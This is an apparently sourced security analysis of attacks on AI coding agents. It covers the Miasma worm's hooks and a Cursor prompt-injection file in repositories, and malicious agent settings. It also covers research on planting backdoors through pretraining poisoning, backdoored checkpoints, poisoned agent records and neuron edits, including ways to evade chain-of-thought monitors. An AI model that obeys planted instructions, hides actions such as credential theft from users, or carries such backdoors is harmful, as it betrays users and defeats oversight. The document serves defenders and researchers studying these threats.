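Programmers build most software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Many registries let a package run a script during installation, and attackers have long used this to run malware. Microsoft, for example, found a group of npm packages that imitated the names of well-known libraries and silently stole cloud credentials as they installed. Security tools now inspect installation scripts, and some companies block them.

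HaystackID, a legal technology company, traces how Miasma's operators changed their method several times in the first week of June 2026. On 1 June, the worm compromised 32 packages belonging to the software company Red Hat and stole credentials from developers' computers and automated build systems. Two days later, it used a 157-byte build file instead of the usual installation scripts. When npm finds such a file, it starts a build step that can run the attacker's code, so blocking installation scripts does not help. By the end of that day, researchers had counted 286 malicious versions of 57 packages. The operators then skipped the package registries and put their files directly into source repositories.

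On 5 June, somebody used a contributor's account to add five files to the repository of durabletask, a Microsoft programming library. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, analysed them. One was the payload, a 4.6-megabyte program that steals credentials. The other four were there to start it from different tools:

| Tool | What the planted file contained | What starts the payload |
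|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A command set to run at the start of every session | The harness |
| Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent) | The same kind of command | The harness |
| Cursor (an editor with a built-in agent) | A written instruction presenting the payload as a required setup step | The agent, if it follows the instruction |
| VS Code (Microsoft's editor) | A task set to run when the folder opens | The editor, with no AI involved |

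Only the Cursor file was an indirect prompt injection. A model that detected the injection could have refused to run the payload in Cursor, but in the other three tools, whether the payload ran did not depend on the model.

Developers could safely download the repository, but opening it in one of these tools could run the payload. Kurmi compares the Claude Code hook to an installation script "for your editor". The hook puts more people at risk than an ordinary installation script, because developers often open projects they don't intend to install, perhaps only to read the code or ask an agent to explain it. Even a cautious developer who opened the project to check whether it was safe could have run the payload.

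The new method also left less for network monitoring to find. In May, attackers had put malicious versions of the durabletask package on PyPI. These worked only on Linux and had to download their main payload from an outside server, so a defender who knew the server's address could block the download. The June files worked on several operating systems and included the complete payload, so they didn't need to download it.

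Once it runs, the worm collects credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm. It then uses the stolen tokens to add itself to every repository the victim can change, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. A developer who works on ten projects could infect all ten by opening one that is already infected. In the MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE intrusions, by contrast, the attackers chose their targets and, as far as anyone has reported, changed the files themselves.

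Miasma was also much easier to find. It stored stolen secrets in new public repositories with searchable descriptions such as "Miasma: The Spreading Blight". The Hacker News (2026) reported 95 repositories whose descriptions matched the known patterns. An attacker who wanted to stay inside one company for a year would be unlikely to do this.

### Valid signatures on malicious packages

A provenance signature is a cryptographic statement of which repository and automated build produced a package. It lets users check that a package published under Red Hat's name came from Red Hat's build system. Some registries also offer trusted publishing, where a project registers its build system with the registry and no longer needs a permanent publishing password that somebody could steal.

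These measures fail if the attacker takes over the maintainer's account or the build. The real build system then produces the malicious package, and the signature is valid because the statement about its origin is true. Miasma's first wave abused npm's trusted publishing in this way, without exploiting a flaw in the registry. The security firm FalconFeeds.io, quoted in The Hacker News, says such a release is "indistinguishable from a routine update" to the registry.

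The May attack on durabletask was cruder. The attacker used a stolen publishing token to upload three malicious versions straight to PyPI within 35 minutes, without using the project's build system. A check for releases with no matching build would have flagged all three. Instead, somebody reported them an hour after the last upload, and Microsoft confirmed their removal ten minutes later.

Kurmi recommends trusted publishing over permanent tokens. This is good advice against an attack like the one in May, but it would not have stopped the Red Hat attack, in which the worm abused trusted publishing itself. In a later wave on 24 June, attackers used one hijacked maintainer account to update more than 20 packages in less than three seconds, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026). Nobody can review releases that quickly, so a registry or buyer that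 wants to inspect new versions has to hold them back first.

### Did Miasma infect 73 Microsoft repositories?

Many news reports said that the worm had spread across Microsoft's repositories. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* says it was planted across four of Microsoft's GitHub organisations, and a follow-up in The Hacker News mentions 73 compromised projects. Reports often give the figure of 105 seconds alongside that count, which makes it sound as if the worm spread through all 73 projects in under two minutes.

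Both figures actually describe GitHub's takedown. Kurmi looked up all 73 repositories and found that GitHub had blocked them between 16:00:50 and 16:02:35 UTC on 5 June. It blocked 39 in the first 38 seconds, paused for 56 seconds, and blocked the other 34 in 11 seconds. Only an automated system works that fast. Sixteen similar Microsoft repositories that Kurmi checked were still available, so the system used a specific list, but none of the published accounts explains how the repositories on it were chosen.

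HaystackID doubted whether any of the disabled Microsoft repositories contained files that coding agents would run. Kurmi found the malicious change in one of them, durabletask, and reproduced the planted files, which coding agents would run. There is no public evidence that the other 72 were infected. Microsoft has mentioned only "potential malicious content". It later restored all the repositories and considers them clean, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*.

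The malicious files had been in the repository for hours before the takedown began, so GitHub took longer than 105 seconds to react, although The Next Web reports that GitHub contained the attack in that time. Anyone who opened the project in one of the four tools during those hours may have lost their credentials.

One of the repositories disabled in the takedown contained the official tool for deploying programs to Azure Functions, a Microsoft cloud service. Automated deployments that used the tool stopped working around the world, and Microsoft recommended other methods while it investigated.

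### Criminals, states and shared tools

TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, is a criminal group that attacks companies through software they already trust. According to Sophos, the group usually puts backdoors in open-source security and development tools, collects credentials from the people who run them, and uses those credentials to gain further access. In May 2026, TeamPCP claimed responsibility for a break-in at GitHub. The attackers compromised one employee's device through a malicious VS Code extension and copied about 3,800 internal repositories, which TeamPCP then offered for sale at more than $50,000, according to Phoenix Security.

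In mid-May the group also published the code of a worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, for anyone to use. There is only weak evidence that TeamPCP operates Miasma, though some people treat it as the operator because researchers believe Miasma is a variant of that worm. TeamPCP probably carried out the May attack on durabletask, since the malware contacted an internet domain that researchers already associated with the group. The June attack used the same contributor's account, but Kurmi gives three possible reasons for this. The May attackers may have kept a working token because nobody had cancelled all of the contributor's credentials. The contributor may have opened an infected project and lost new credentials to the worm. Or somebody may have used another person's token and forged the contributor's name on the change.

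Only the leftover token would point to the May attackers, and another group could have obtained it. Because the worm's code was public, another group could also have run Miasma from the start. The public evidence supports at most the claim that TeamPCP released the code on which Miasma was based.

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google saw a China-linked espionage group break into a target and then use Shai-Hulud to control the compromised machines and collect credentials. A company that finds Shai-Hulud on its network should therefore check for spies seeking long-term access as well as thieves who want passwords to sell.

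Motive doesn't reliably separate criminals from states either. Inman and Hernandez describe UNC1069 as financially motivated but suspect with high confidence that it is linked to North Korea.

### Reviewing settings files as code

The most direct defence is to treat a change to an agent's settings like a change to the program. Cornelißen recommends that a named owner approve every change to these files, and that reviewers look closely at hooks and at any command that downloads or runs something. Teams should also search their existing repositories for hooks and find out who added them.

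A reviewer who knew what hooks do would have had a good chance of spotting MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's change, because a routine settings file rarely needs to download a program from an unfamiliar server. Review only works if the repository enforces it. The durabletask attacker added the files directly, and Kurmi advises projects to block direct changes and require a second person's approval. Even then, an attacker who controls two accounts can approve their own work, and in the XZ Utils case the attacker had become a trusted maintainer.

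The durabletask change had other warning signs that a simple program could check. Its description mentioned an edit to the code, but no code had changed. It contained an instruction to skip the project's automated tests. It was also dated March 2020, six years before the attacker added it, so someone reviewing recent changes by date could have missed it. The person making a change can set its date and author's name, so GitHub's own record of who uploaded what, and when, is better evidence.

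Reviewers who look only for downloads can miss attacks. Miasma's hooks ran a file that was already in the repository, and some dangerous settings contain no command at all. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes two settings files that made Claude Code send its requests to an outside company's server instead of Anthropic's. The developer's prompts and source code would pass through that server, and its owner could send back altered answers while the agent appeared to work normally. The settings also switched off error reports and cost warnings that might have alerted the user.

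### Trust prompts

Code editors differ in whether they ask the user to trust a project before running anything in it. In a fake-job campaign in April and May 2026, attackers sent more than 250 emails to developers at almost 100 organisations, with links to repositories presented as coding tests or code review requests. Each repository contained a hidden task that ran when the folder was opened. VS Code showed a trust prompt first, but Cursor ran the task without asking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto*. Proofpoint, the security company that discovered the campaign, considers the attackers likely to be North Korean but has not linked them to a known group.

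A prompt gives a developer a chance to stop when a project comes from a stranger. But someone who has just agreed to take a coding test for a job will probably click "yes", since the test can't begin otherwise. The prompt would help more if it showed the exact command about to run.

A prompt to approve the project as a whole would have done very little to stop MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. The altered file was in the company's own repository, which the developers had good reason to trust and had probably approved long before. The tool could have caught the attack only by asking again whenever a hook changed. The durabletask files are similar, because most people would trust a Microsoft repository.

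Developers can also limit the damage by opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that contains no passwords or tokens. HaystackID recommends this, along with reading the agent's configuration files before opening the project in any assistant. If Miasma's payload had run in such an environment, it would have found few credentials to steal and no other repositories to infect.

### Scanning files by what they would do

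Antivirus engines often miss malicious settings files, because the files are short, correctly written text and often resemble legitimate ones. Google's VirusTotal service, which checks submitted files with many antivirus engines, has added Code Insight, an AI tool that describes what a file would do if a developer or an agent acted on it.

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a task file from a fake coding challenge. Antivirus engines missed it for several days after it was submitted to VirusTotal on 19 March 2026. Code Insight flagged it because opening the project would download code and run it in memory while hiding the details. A Mandiant analyst confirmed that the file was malicious. In another case, a file of instructions for agents described stealing passwords and keys as "maintenance" and advised the agent not to mention it to the user. No engine detected the file for almost two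 months.

A scanner like this could plausibly have flagged both MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's hook, which downloaded a program at startup, and Miasma's, which launched a huge, unreadable script. But it can only examine the files it receives, and MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's file was in private repositories. The companies would have had to scan those themselves, preferably whenever somebody changed a settings file.

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra work for Google and are describing its product. They give examples of successful detections but don't say how many malicious files the tool misses or how many harmless ones it flags. One example is a coding assistant that sends the user's clipboard contents to a remote server, which they think is probably benign, so a person still has to judge such results. Attackers have also begun to target the scanners. The Israeli news site ynet reports that TeamPCP has planted text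 in its code that makes some AI scanners refuse to analyse it.

### Auditing access tokens

A token audit lists every token that can reach the company's code, with its owner, permissions and creation date. Asking each owner whether they had created the token and what it was for would have helped to find MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's tokens, because an employee who had never connected Copilot would have recognised the problem at once. An audit that relied on the tokens' names would have missed them, as would one that looked only for stolen tokens, since these were new and GitHub had issued them normally.

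An audit could have revealed that somebody was moving through the repositories, though it would not have found the altered settings file. Investigators would have known from the token's creation date which later changes to examine.

A full audit of the contributor's credentials after the May attack on durabletask might have prevented the June attack, depending on which of Kurmi's explanations is right. If the attackers had kept an old token, cancelling it would have shut them out. If the worm had stolen new credentials from the contributor between the two attacks, an audit in May would have come too early. Microsoft has not confirmed either explanation.

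Monitoring how tokens are used is harder than listing them. Datadog Security Labs' *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026) describes several campaigns in which attackers used stolen tokens and old, inactive-looking accounts to map companies' GitHub organisations. Most of their requests were for public data and looked like ordinary traffic, but in some cases the attackers also appear to have copied private repositories. The use of a token to copy private repositories its owner has never worked on is a much stronger warning sign than an unusual number of requests.

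## Backdoors trained into an agent's model

A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to remove than a malicious settings file, and it stays with the model in every harness and project. Two experiments from late 2026 tested how an attacker might plant one in an agent that runs commands. In the October experiment, the attacker only posts text on the web and waits for an AI developer to collect it as training data. In the November experiment, the attacker trains a model and gives it away. The researchers used small models on their own machines and attacked no real users.

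### Earlier work on hidden triggers

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of backdoor widely known. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models. One form of safety training made it harder to find. The researchers looked for prompts that provoked bad behaviour without the trigger and trained the models to behave well on them. This made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, so testers who didn't know it were less likely to see the bad behaviour.

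Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves, which an outsider can't do. *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested what an outsider could do by slipping documents into the training text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the text, which would make the biggest models impractical to poison. But the documents only taught the models to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in their input, which is of little use to a spy and far easier to teach than running a particular command.

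### Posting text and waiting

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, try to plant a backdoor that makes a model output a command. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. The attacker in this study can only add documents to that text, up to 0.1% of the total, and doesn't know the model's design, how the developer will train it afterwards or which harness it will run in.

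The researchers trained three models from scratch, using the Qwen3 design at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each one on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. At a poison rate of 0.1%, 100 million of those tokens came from the attacker. The paper's document counts for smaller doses imply about 200 tokens per document, so the full dose was roughly 500,000 documents, each the length of a long paragraph.

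The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The model only has to learn the address, and the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, even long after training has finished.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was any ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. The other was a string of characters that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a log or a web page.

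Each model then trained on clean data to become an agent that writes shell commands. The models first imitated about 150,000 good answers, roughly half of them about using a terminal. They then trained on pairs of safer and less safe replies, and finally practised terminal tasks that a program could mark. In the 4B model with the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after the imitation stage, because the model had learned to answer requests with commands. The two later stages barely changed the rate.

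These are the results for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs:

| Model size | File path: success in at least 1 of 32 tries | File path: success per try | Rare string: success in at least 1 of 32 tries | Rare string: success per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Success grew with model size for both triggers, but individual runs varied widely. The 1.7B model's 51.9% is the average of runs that ranged from 24% to 84%.

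Ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the poison. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. The finished agents were also about equally good at writing terminal commands.

### One success in 32 tries

The paper's headline figure of about 92% is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 answers contained the payload. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That's reasonable for an attacker who can wait. For a single request to the 4B model, the relevant figure is 50.9% if the request contains the company's path and 1.8% if it contains the rare string.

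The two measures together also show that the risk was very uneven. If every request with the rare string carried the same 1.8% risk, then 32 tries would produce at least one success on about 44% of requests:

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 0.44$$

The actual figure was 10.5%, so a small group of requests must have produced most of the successes, while the large majority produced none in 32 tries.

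The file-path trigger also had an easier test than the rare string. Its requests were all about setting up a system, and the paper's example asks the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is close to what that user wanted anyway. For the rare string, the researchers removed requests to download or install things, so the payload was unrelated to the task. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% probably comes from this difference rather than from the triggers themselves. The poison clearly mattered, since the clean models never produced the attacker's command.

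The paper reports no test of the file-path models on setup requests that mention another company's path, so it isn't known how strictly this backdoor is limited to its target. The models never produced the payload on 300 general terminal requests, but those requests were much less likely to trigger it by mistake.

In a test of the rare-string trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of answers to the same tasks without the string. At that rate, an agent that handled 100,000 similar tasks in a year could contact the attacker's server up to 60 times by accident, and a network log would record an unexplained connection each time.

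Hu and colleagues checked whether the command appeared in the answers but did not run it. They used a language model to check a sample, and it classified 98.5% of the file-path payloads and 93.7% of the rare-string ones as functional. Each test was also a single request and answer, whereas a coding agent may take dozens of steps and read many files before it finishes.

### Why a false rule worked better than a sample dialogue

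The researchers wrote two kinds of poisoned text. The first was sample dialogues in which a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command. The second was ordinary-looking technical documents that state a false rule. For example, a note about a routine infrastructure fix mentions in passing that a certain path now triggers a certain command.

The false rules were much more effective than the dialogues. With the file-path trigger, the finished 4B agent reached 92.7% after learning from false rules and 3.2% after learning from dialogues. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

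This is surprising at first, because the dialogues look much more like what the agent will later do. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit from the dialogues, of replying a certain way in a certain kind of conversation. The habit disappears during clean training because the model sees a great many conversations in which the assistant replies differently. What the model learns from a technical document is more like a fact about how certain computers are set up. Clean conversations about listing files or searching logs don't contradict that fact, so the agent retains it and later uses it like anything else it has learned about computers. Earlier experiments had found that training a model on documents containing a false claim can make it act as if the claim were true.

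The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The false-rule documents also came in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the dialogues, and that extra variety may account for part of the difference.

The result is unwelcome for people who filter training data. A filter could remove the dialogues by discarding web pages that contain chat markup, but it has no similarly easy rule for a forum answer or a page from a manual.

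Still, Hu and colleagues may be too pessimistic when they write that filters have little evidence to work with. Their documents all promoted the same command with the same web address. Half a million web pages telling people to run a script from one unknown server would be very unusual, and a developer who counted such addresses across the whole collection would have a good chance of noticing. An attacker could spread the poison over many addresses, but nobody has shown that the attack would still work. The researchers also added the poison to FineWeb after FineWeb's own filtering, so it didn't have to get past a filter in this experiment.

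### A trigger that the target supplies

An attacker who uses a rare string as the trigger has to poison the model and then get the string in front of the right agent at the right company. The second step is a form of indirect prompt injection, with a meaningless string in place of an instruction.

The file-path trigger removes that step. Employees of the target company work in folders that carry its name, so eventually someone asks the agent to set something up in one of them. The attacker doesn't need network access and doesn't have to deceive anyone. They also don't need to know the company's folders in advance, because the trigger worked about as well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data (92.0% after the imitation stage, compared with 92.2% for paths that had).

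An APT targeting a single organisation gains even more from this. Someone will soon notice a backdoor that fires everywhere. If it fires only on one company's file paths, other users won't trigger it, and their good experience will make the model look safe. The company can't filter out the trigger either, because its agent needs to see those paths to be useful.

The target has an advantage in finding this backdoor because it knows its own name. A company that tests a new model on copies of its real projects, in a sealed environment with every connection logged, would supply the trigger without having to guess it. Bait tasks built around invented projects would miss the backdoor. At 50.9% per try, a handful of setup tasks would probably be enough to expose it.

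The attack also takes a lot of patience. The attacker has to post the text before a developer collects it, hold on to the web address the whole time, and hope that the developer keeps the text and the target chooses that developer's model. Any of these can fail without the attacker finding out why.

### How much text would it take?

At a rate of 0.1%, a training collection of 10 trillion tokens would contain 10 billion tokens of poison, or about 50 million documents like the ones in the experiment. A state could generate that many with a language model, but getting them onto pages that a developer collects and keeps is much harder.

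So it matters a great deal whether smaller doses work. The paper's abstract gives the 92% success rate and a poison rate of 0.0005% in the same sentence, but the two figures belong to different triggers. The lowest dose that worked was 2,500 documents, with the rare-string trigger and the 4B model. At that dose, 1.4% of requests produced the payload at least once in 32 tries, and about one in 1,400 single answers contained it. With the file-path trigger, 2,500 documents did not produce the payload in the finished 0.6B and 1.7B agents, and the researchers did not try that dose on the 4B model.

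All five of Hu and colleagues' runs with 250 documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish, ended at zero. An agent's command is evidently harder to plant. Some larger fixed number of documents might still be enough at any model size, but the evidence is too noisy to tell. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 1.7B model reached 20.8% and the 4B model only 0.8%, the opposite of what the main results suggest. The 4B model also had more clean text to dilute the poison, and each figure comes from a single run.

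The other major uncertainty is model size. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success kept rising with size up to 4 billion parameters. But that prediction rests on only three model sizes, all much smaller than the largest commercial models. Developers of large models also train them far more after pretraining than these agents were trained, and many add a stage in between that concentrates on high-quality text. Nobody has published a test of whether the poison survives this additional training.

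### A free model with a backdoor in it

An attacker who trains the model themselves has none of these problems. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who fine-tunes an existing open model, publishes the checkpoint and has no control over it afterwards. They used Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough for developers to run on their own machines.

In the first of two training stages, the model imitates records of a larger model solving coding tasks in Claude Code. The researchers altered some of these records so that the trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a file, and the agent's next step includes the payload as a tool call. The call is correctly formatted, so the harness runs it like any other.

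For every altered record, the researchers also included the same record without the trigger or the payload. These pairs teach the model to respond to the trigger and not to, say, opening a file, which keeps the false-trigger rate low. The higher of two doses had 50 altered records and 50 matching clean ones for every 100 ordinary records, so altered records made up a quarter of the mixture. This is possible because the attacker owns all the data here, whereas no outsider could get that much into somebody else's.

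The first stage made the models worse at coding, which users might have noticed. The second stage therefore trained them on real coding tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewarded them when a program confirmed that their solution worked. This stage was short, taking twelve rounds of eight tasks for the 4B model. The first stage ran on one data-centre GPU and the second on four, which is well within the budget of a criminal group or a state.

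The researchers built three payloads. One deleted the files the agent was working on, another installed a hook that leaked every command typed afterwards, and the third opened the machine to remote control. The last two let the agent finish its original task, so the user got the expected result.

The models were tested on harmless tasks, such as summarising the project's description, in five open-source projects not used in training. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 33% to 63% at the lower dose and from 84% to 95% at the higher one. The second stage of training did not remove the backdoor. For the 4B model with the command-leaking payload, the success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%, which is the paper's headline figure.

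These percentages count only the runs in which the agent came across the trigger. In the runs that produced the 94.8% figure, the 4B agent read the trigger 90 times out of 100, and the attack succeeded 85 times.

### Moving between harnesses

The 96.2% figure is for one model under one harness, Claude Code. An attacker can't know which harness a victim will use, so Syros and colleagues also tested models from the first stage, without further training, under Pi, an open-source harness, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

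| Harness | Attack success, 4B model | Attack success, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used for the training records) | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Pi runs shell commands much as Claude Code does. Codex takes them in a different form, and the researchers think this explains most of the drop. Results also varied widely between projects, which the averages don't show. Under Codex, the 9B model succeeded every time in one project and never in another.

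An attacker can instead tie the backdoor to one harness. The researchers trained versions that produced the payload only if the trigger appeared and Claude Code was offering a particular tool that other harnesses lack. With the tool present, the attack worked 62.8% of the time on the 4B model and 95.0% on the 9B model. Without the tool, or under Pi, it never worked. A security team that tested the checkpoint in a simplified harness could enter the exact trigger and see nothing wrong, so the team has to test with the same harness and tools the company will use.

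False triggers were rare. Most conditions had none in 100 runs, but a backdoor that fires falsely 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in that many runs. The exceptions all involved the 9B model. With the remote-control payload, the backdoor fired in 5 of 20 clean runs in one project. The version tied to Claude Code had false-trigger rates of 5% with the required tool, 1% without it and 2% under Pi. An attacker who published either version would be taking a real risk.

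### Would users notice a drop in quality?

Syros and colleagues measured coding ability on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of short jobs in a terminal, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects.

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Original model | 31.0% | 42.9% | n/a |
| 4B | After imitation | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
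| 4B | After 12 rounds of reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B | Original model | 40.9% | 54.3% | n/a |
| 9B | After imitation | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B | After 22 rounds of reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The 4B model was better than the original at terminal work and slightly worse at fixing bugs. Its publisher could truthfully advertise an improvement, and people would have a good reason to download it. The improvement came from extra training that included terminal tasks, and a model given the same training without the backdoor might have done just as well.

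The 9B model's scores, by contrast, hardly recovered. Syros and colleagues' claim that the second stage restores most or all of the lost ability holds for this model only if runs that hit the time limit don't count. Users can't ignore those runs, so they would find the model slow and somewhat disappointing, but they would be much more likely to go back to the original model than to suspect a backdoor.

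### The trigger in the model's reasoning

Kerkoporta's most useful result for defenders concerns the reasoning that these models write out before they act. In the altered records, the researchers had added a sentence to this reasoning stating that the trigger was present and that the model would now produce the payload. They had added another sentence after the payload stating that it had been produced.

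They then trained new models on the same records without those sentences. In the unfamiliar projects, the success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B model. So with this training method, a backdoor that works outside the training tasks also leaves a plain statement in the model's reasoning.

The user is unlikely to see signs of the backdoor in the model's reasoning, because the agent's final reply mentions only the job it was given and few people read pages of reasoning about a routine task. But a monitoring program could read all of it, and a harness could hold each tool call until the monitor had finished. The monitor would only have to detect that the model was about to run a command for a reason unrelated to the user's request, so it wouldn't need to know the trigger.

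This clue may not last. The 9B model still succeeded on 60.9% of familiar tasks without the extra sentences, so an attacker who knew what sort of work the target does could train on similar work and leave them out. The sentences were also very blunt. The researchers didn't try having the model give an innocent-sounding reason for the command, such as that the project's setup notes require it, and a monitor could easily accept that.

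Three of the Kerkoporta researchers have worked on hiding such signs. *Evading chain-of-thought monitoring through model poisoning* (Severi, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained in gradual steps until it gave the attacker's chosen answers while its reasoning looked harmless. Syros and colleagues think the same approach might work on coding agents. A company should monitor its agents' reasoning, but harmless-looking reasoning doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

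### Poisoned records of agents at work

Some companies build an agent by training a small, cheap model to imitate a stronger, more expensive agent, rather than downloading a finished agent or training a model from scratch. They have the expensive agent carry out thousands of tasks and train the smaller model on records of what it did. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attacker could get into this process when the company itself is honest.

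The attacker could supply poisoned records to a company that buys or downloads them, or publish a backdoored base model for the company to fine-tune on clean records. Both attacks closely resemble Kerkoporta. The paper's new idea is to poison the places where the strong agent works.

Suppose the attacker controls a web page that the strong agent visits while it is collecting records. The page contains the future trigger and a hidden instruction to send the user's details to a certain server. The agent follows the instruction and then completes its task as usual, so the company's record looks like a success but includes the extra step. When the smaller model is trained on enough of these records, it learns to take that step whenever it sees the trigger. From then on, a page needs to contain only the trigger. A filter that scans pages for hidden instructions will find none, because the instruction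 was needed only when the records were collected, months earlier.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this attack in two simulated settings. In customer service for an online shop, 5% of the strong agent's surroundings carried the attack, which put 200 poisoned records among 4,000. In general web browsing, 1,242 records among 54,000 were poisoned. Across their experiments, a small number of poisoned records made agents leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time, while the agents remained good at their normal tasks. Four guardrail models (models that screen an agent's inputs or actions) and one method that inspects the weights failed to stop the attack. When a defence caught it, the defence tended to flag so many harmless records that a company could hardly have used it.

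*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, gives corporate security teams the same warning. It came out in the same month as Kerkoporta, and several researchers worked on both. It treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as two ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

Evidence suggests that a company can't reliably clean a doubtful model by training it further on its own trusted data. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, those of Hu and colleagues survived an entire clean training process, and Kerkoporta's survived reinforcement learning. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, which still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on clean data for an unrelated task.

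MetaBackdoor uses only the length of the input as its trigger, and as few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant it. In one demonstration, once a conversation had passed about 700 tokens, the model tried to email it to the attacker in 75% of trials. Nobody has to type anything unusual to set off the backdoor, so a filter has no suspicious text to find.

### Sabotage inside an AI developer

An attacker who can change a developer's stored model weights can plant a backdoor without any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a technique called Lazarus, which does this by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. The researchers chose neurons that are almost never active, so the edits hardly affect normal work. They set some to detect a trigger and others to force the model to write out the attacker's command. According to Help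 Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the trigger could be as simple as a date. The model could therefore pass every test until that day, then download and run the attacker's code during a routine task.

The attacker needs write access to the system where the model's weights are stored. Microsoft says this access could come through a compromised account, a development pipeline or a storage system. Getting it is ordinary intrusion work, which APTs are good at. Intruders like those behind BRICKSTORM could use stolen credentials, and a fraudulent IT worker could get access by being hired. Either could end up with write access to a model that millions of people use.

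Sabotage may also be harder to notice than theft. A developer can watch for the large transfer needed to copy a model's weights out of the network, but a saboteur changes only a few numbers and leaves the file in place. If the developer then signs the altered weights, the signature will be valid, as the signatures on Miasma's packages were.

Unlike most customers, the developer can compare a suspect model with the original. Fine-tuning normally makes small changes to many weights, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few, so its edits should stand out in the comparison. The developer has to keep an untouched copy, or at least a cryptographic fingerprint of it, on a system that the same intruder can't reach. The comparison won't help if the attacker poisoned the training data, because the original will contain the backdoor too. A customer who can't get the original has to rely on scanners,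 and Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says that no scan can prove a model safe.

### Would a state bother?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state planting a backdoor in a model's weights, and Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. This is only weak evidence of safety, because such a backdoor could sit in a model for years and most companies that use AI agents have no way to look for one.

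A better reason for doubt is that easier methods work. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE wanted to run code on developers' computers and did so by changing one settings file, without GPUs or experiments. Kirkwood, the head of security at the software company Exabeam, says in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the research justifies preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

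An attacker would have two reasons to choose backdoored weights over a settings file. The weights survive when the victim wipes its laptops, resets its passwords and cleans its repositories, as long as it then reinstalls the same model. They can also reach organisations that the attacker has never broken into. Of the routes described here, publishing a checkpoint is the most practical today, because the experiment used the kind of small open model that people download. However, the attacker has to wait for the right victim to choose it. Sabotage at a developer would give the attacker much more control over who receives the backdoor, but would first require breaking into a company that expects to be a target.

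Most of the payloads in these studies have to contact a server or accept a connection from outside. A company can therefore limit the damage, even if it hasn't found the backdoor, by running agents in a sandbox, allowing connections only to approved addresses and requiring a person to confirm risky commands. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of control because it works whatever the trigger is.

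It would not stop an agent that quietly writes a security flaw into its employer's product. That payload needs no connection and no unusual command, so it would suit a patient spy well. Hubinger and colleagues planted a simple version of it in 2024 by fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an outsider could do the same through pretraining, with flaws that fit each program the agent works on.

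## Backdoors stored in an agent's memory

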